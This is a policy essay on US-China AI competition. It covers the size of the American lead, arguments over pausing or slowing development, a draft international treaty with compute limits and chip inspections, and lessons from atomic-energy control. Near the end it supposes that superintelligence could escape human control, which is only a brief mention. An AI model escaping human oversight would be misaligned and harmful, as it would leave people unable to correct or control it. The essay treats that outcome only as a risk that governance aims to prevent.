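The American lead in chips is larger than the lead in models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Feith (2026) told the Senate's banking committee in June that China's best AI chips were falling further behind, and Anthropic also describes a substantial lead in computing power. All three support export controls, so they have a reason to stress the lead that the controls protect. A lead of years in chips has so far produced a lead of only months in models, which suggests that Chinese developers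 can partly make up for worse chips.

Uncertainty about the United States' lead makes a long pause riskier. If the lead is equally likely to be three or nine months, a six-month pause equals the average lead but has a 50% chance of leaving the United States three months behind.

### Keep going, slow down or stop

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would give the lead to an authoritarian state. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent calls the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But a country doesn't lose its lead by pausing for less time than it is ahead. The argument is much stronger against stopping alone for a year than against stopping for six weeks. Mowshowitz thinks the American advantage is large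 enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why models should matter more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. These questions concern how bad it would be for the United States to lose the race. If falling a few months behind did little harm, the United States could reasonably use up its whole lead by waiting. If the first country to build superintelligence gained decisive power, as Tan assumes, even a small chance of coming second would be a serious risk.

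Amodei wants to slow down without stopping. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Besides a slowdown among democratic countries, he wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. If the controls work, they lower v, so the same lead allows a longer slowdown.

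Lifland thinks Amodei believes a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project expects that reducing the risk that far would take much longer than the American lead allows. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume only if talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

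A pause during the talks uses up lead that might be more valuable later. Suppose the United States starts with a six-month lead and must pause for three months to have any chance of a deal. A deal would allow ten years of safety research on the finished system before launch. Without one, the United States could still spend its remaining lead on a pause between finishing the system and launching it. On Bostrom's schedule, pausing for talks reduces the expected risk only if it has more than about a 20 percent chance of producing a deal. If safety research progressed at the same rate throughout, the pause would sacrifice no safety progress, because three months of research now would be worth as much as three months later. A government therefore has a reason to save its lead if it expects safety research to progress faster in the last few months before launch.

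### What the two sides would agree to

*AI 2040* describes Plan A, the deal the AI Futures Project would prefer. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and then advance slowly together. The dates are part of a policy recommendation, and the project wants something like Plan A sooner.

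In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter agreement that could last for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every state.

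The main limits concern computing power, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Unrestricted by size |
| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in monitored facilities |
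| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned |

The upper limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and give inspectors physical access. They would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, which makes the research easier to monitor.

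*Executive summary*, an outside account of *AI 2040*, gives two objections to a complete pause: it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and a longer pause gives secret projects more time to succeed. Plan A has a different weakness, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, AI could improve itself much faster than if there had never been a deal. Plan A therefore preserves the option to wait at first but makes losing it later more dangerous.

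### Why an agreement could become harder to verify

Inspectors can find a large data centre because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. But better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a job that needs 1,600 chips today would need 16. Runs that the draft bans today would then need no approval unless the parties had lowered the limits.

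The draft's ban on research is meant to slow this decline but can't do so until the agreement exists. If governments sign two years later, they may have to monitor clusters about one ninth the size. A single discovery could have a similar effect without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone gave a 7.2-fold saving.

Waiting also makes existing AI harder to control. A ban on training is enough only if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Once someone has, governments would also have to control who runs it, and Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their best models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and posted its weights within two weeks. Scher and colleagues write that large secret state facilities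 probably didn't exist in 2025 but may appear once governments recognise what is at stake.

Technical progress could also help inspectors. Chips that can prove what they are being used for would reduce the need for people on site, but that technology is at an early stage. Inspectors would still have to know where the chips were, which gets harder as more chips spread around the world.

### Why governments could become more willing

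The danger is clearer than it was in 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

The two governments have also started to talk. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. Bessent expected that dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This broadens an earlier joint pledge to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Brookings, *How will AI influence US-China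 relations in the next 5 years?*).

None of this requires either country to slow down. A week before the Shenzhen meeting ended, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same on 17 November. The channel also doesn't let either side see what the other is training, the kind of information that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. In the week of the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that China rents in other countries.

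Governments may become more willing to make a deal while becoming less able to verify it. Suppose that over three successive periods, the chance that two governments both want a deal rises from 5 to 20 to 50 percent, while the chance that they could verify one falls from 80 to 50 to 10 percent. If the two are independent, the chance of a workable deal is 4, then 10, then 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the chance of a deal doesn't have to shrink steadily, and that waiting until the danger is obvious doesn't have to improve it. If governments began registering chips early and kept the chance of verification at 50 percent, the last figure would be 25 percent. Each country could start registering chips at home before either had agreed to slow down.

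### The control of atomic energy

The United States faced a similar choice when it alone had the atomic bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, written largely by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous atomic work. The report argued that inspecting national plants wouldn't be enough, because the same plants could serve power stations or bombs. Under its plan, only the authority could run such plants, so any national plant would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The 16-chip limit in the draft AI agreement follows the same reasoning.

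In June, Bernard Baruch presented a modified plan to the United Nations. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December, ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted because the Soviet Union did not consent to it.

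The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. That summer, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. American leaders who relied on that estimate thought they could wait about four years longer than they actually could.

Historians disagree about whether there was ever a real chance of agreement. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other demanded. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original report, thought Baruch's terms on punishment would almost certainly rule out Soviet acceptance, which leaves open whether a softer offer would have worked. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway doubts that greater American openness would have stopped Stalin from wanting his own bomb. Some see a possible missed chance in 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged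 Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before the bomb existed. They refused, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded.

If Holloway is right, an agreement was never possible, even before the Soviet test. The American lead may itself have been an obstacle, because the United States wouldn't give up its advantage until international controls worked, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept those controls while the United States kept the bomb. China could raise the same objection to Amodei's combination of coordination and export controls. The United States could also use the export controls in bargaining, if it were willing to relax them in return for inspections.

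In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests except underground, where they couldn't agree on inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles that each could count by satellite, and in 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles and to let inspectors check. Clearer danger and better verification probably helped make these agreements possible, as optimists about an AI agreement would expect.

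But these treaties achieved much less than the 1946 plan would have. That plan was meant to leave no country with atomic bombs. By the mid-1980s, there were about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the world. Some agreement had become more likely with time, but the original one was no longer possible. The later treaties also depended on both countries surviving the years in between and on neither gaining permanent control over the other. If superintelligence escaped human control or gave one state decisive power, there might be no later negotiations.

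### An agreement that came first

Rivals can sometimes agree to give something up before either has it, as they did in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where neither superpower had stationed any, and forbids countries from claiming the Moon, which nobody reached until two and a half years later. Both superpowers already had the rockets and warheads needed to put bombs in orbit. But orbiting bombs offered few advantages over missiles on the ground, so both could give them up without losing much, and the treaty didn't provide for inspecting satellites.

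The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions is similar, because neither government says it wants AI to start a war on its own. A halt to superintelligence development would also come before the capability exists, but both sides would give up much more. Volz and Metz report that both governments see the AI race as decisive for military and economic power, so each would want much stronger proof that the other had stopped than the Outer Space Treaty provides.
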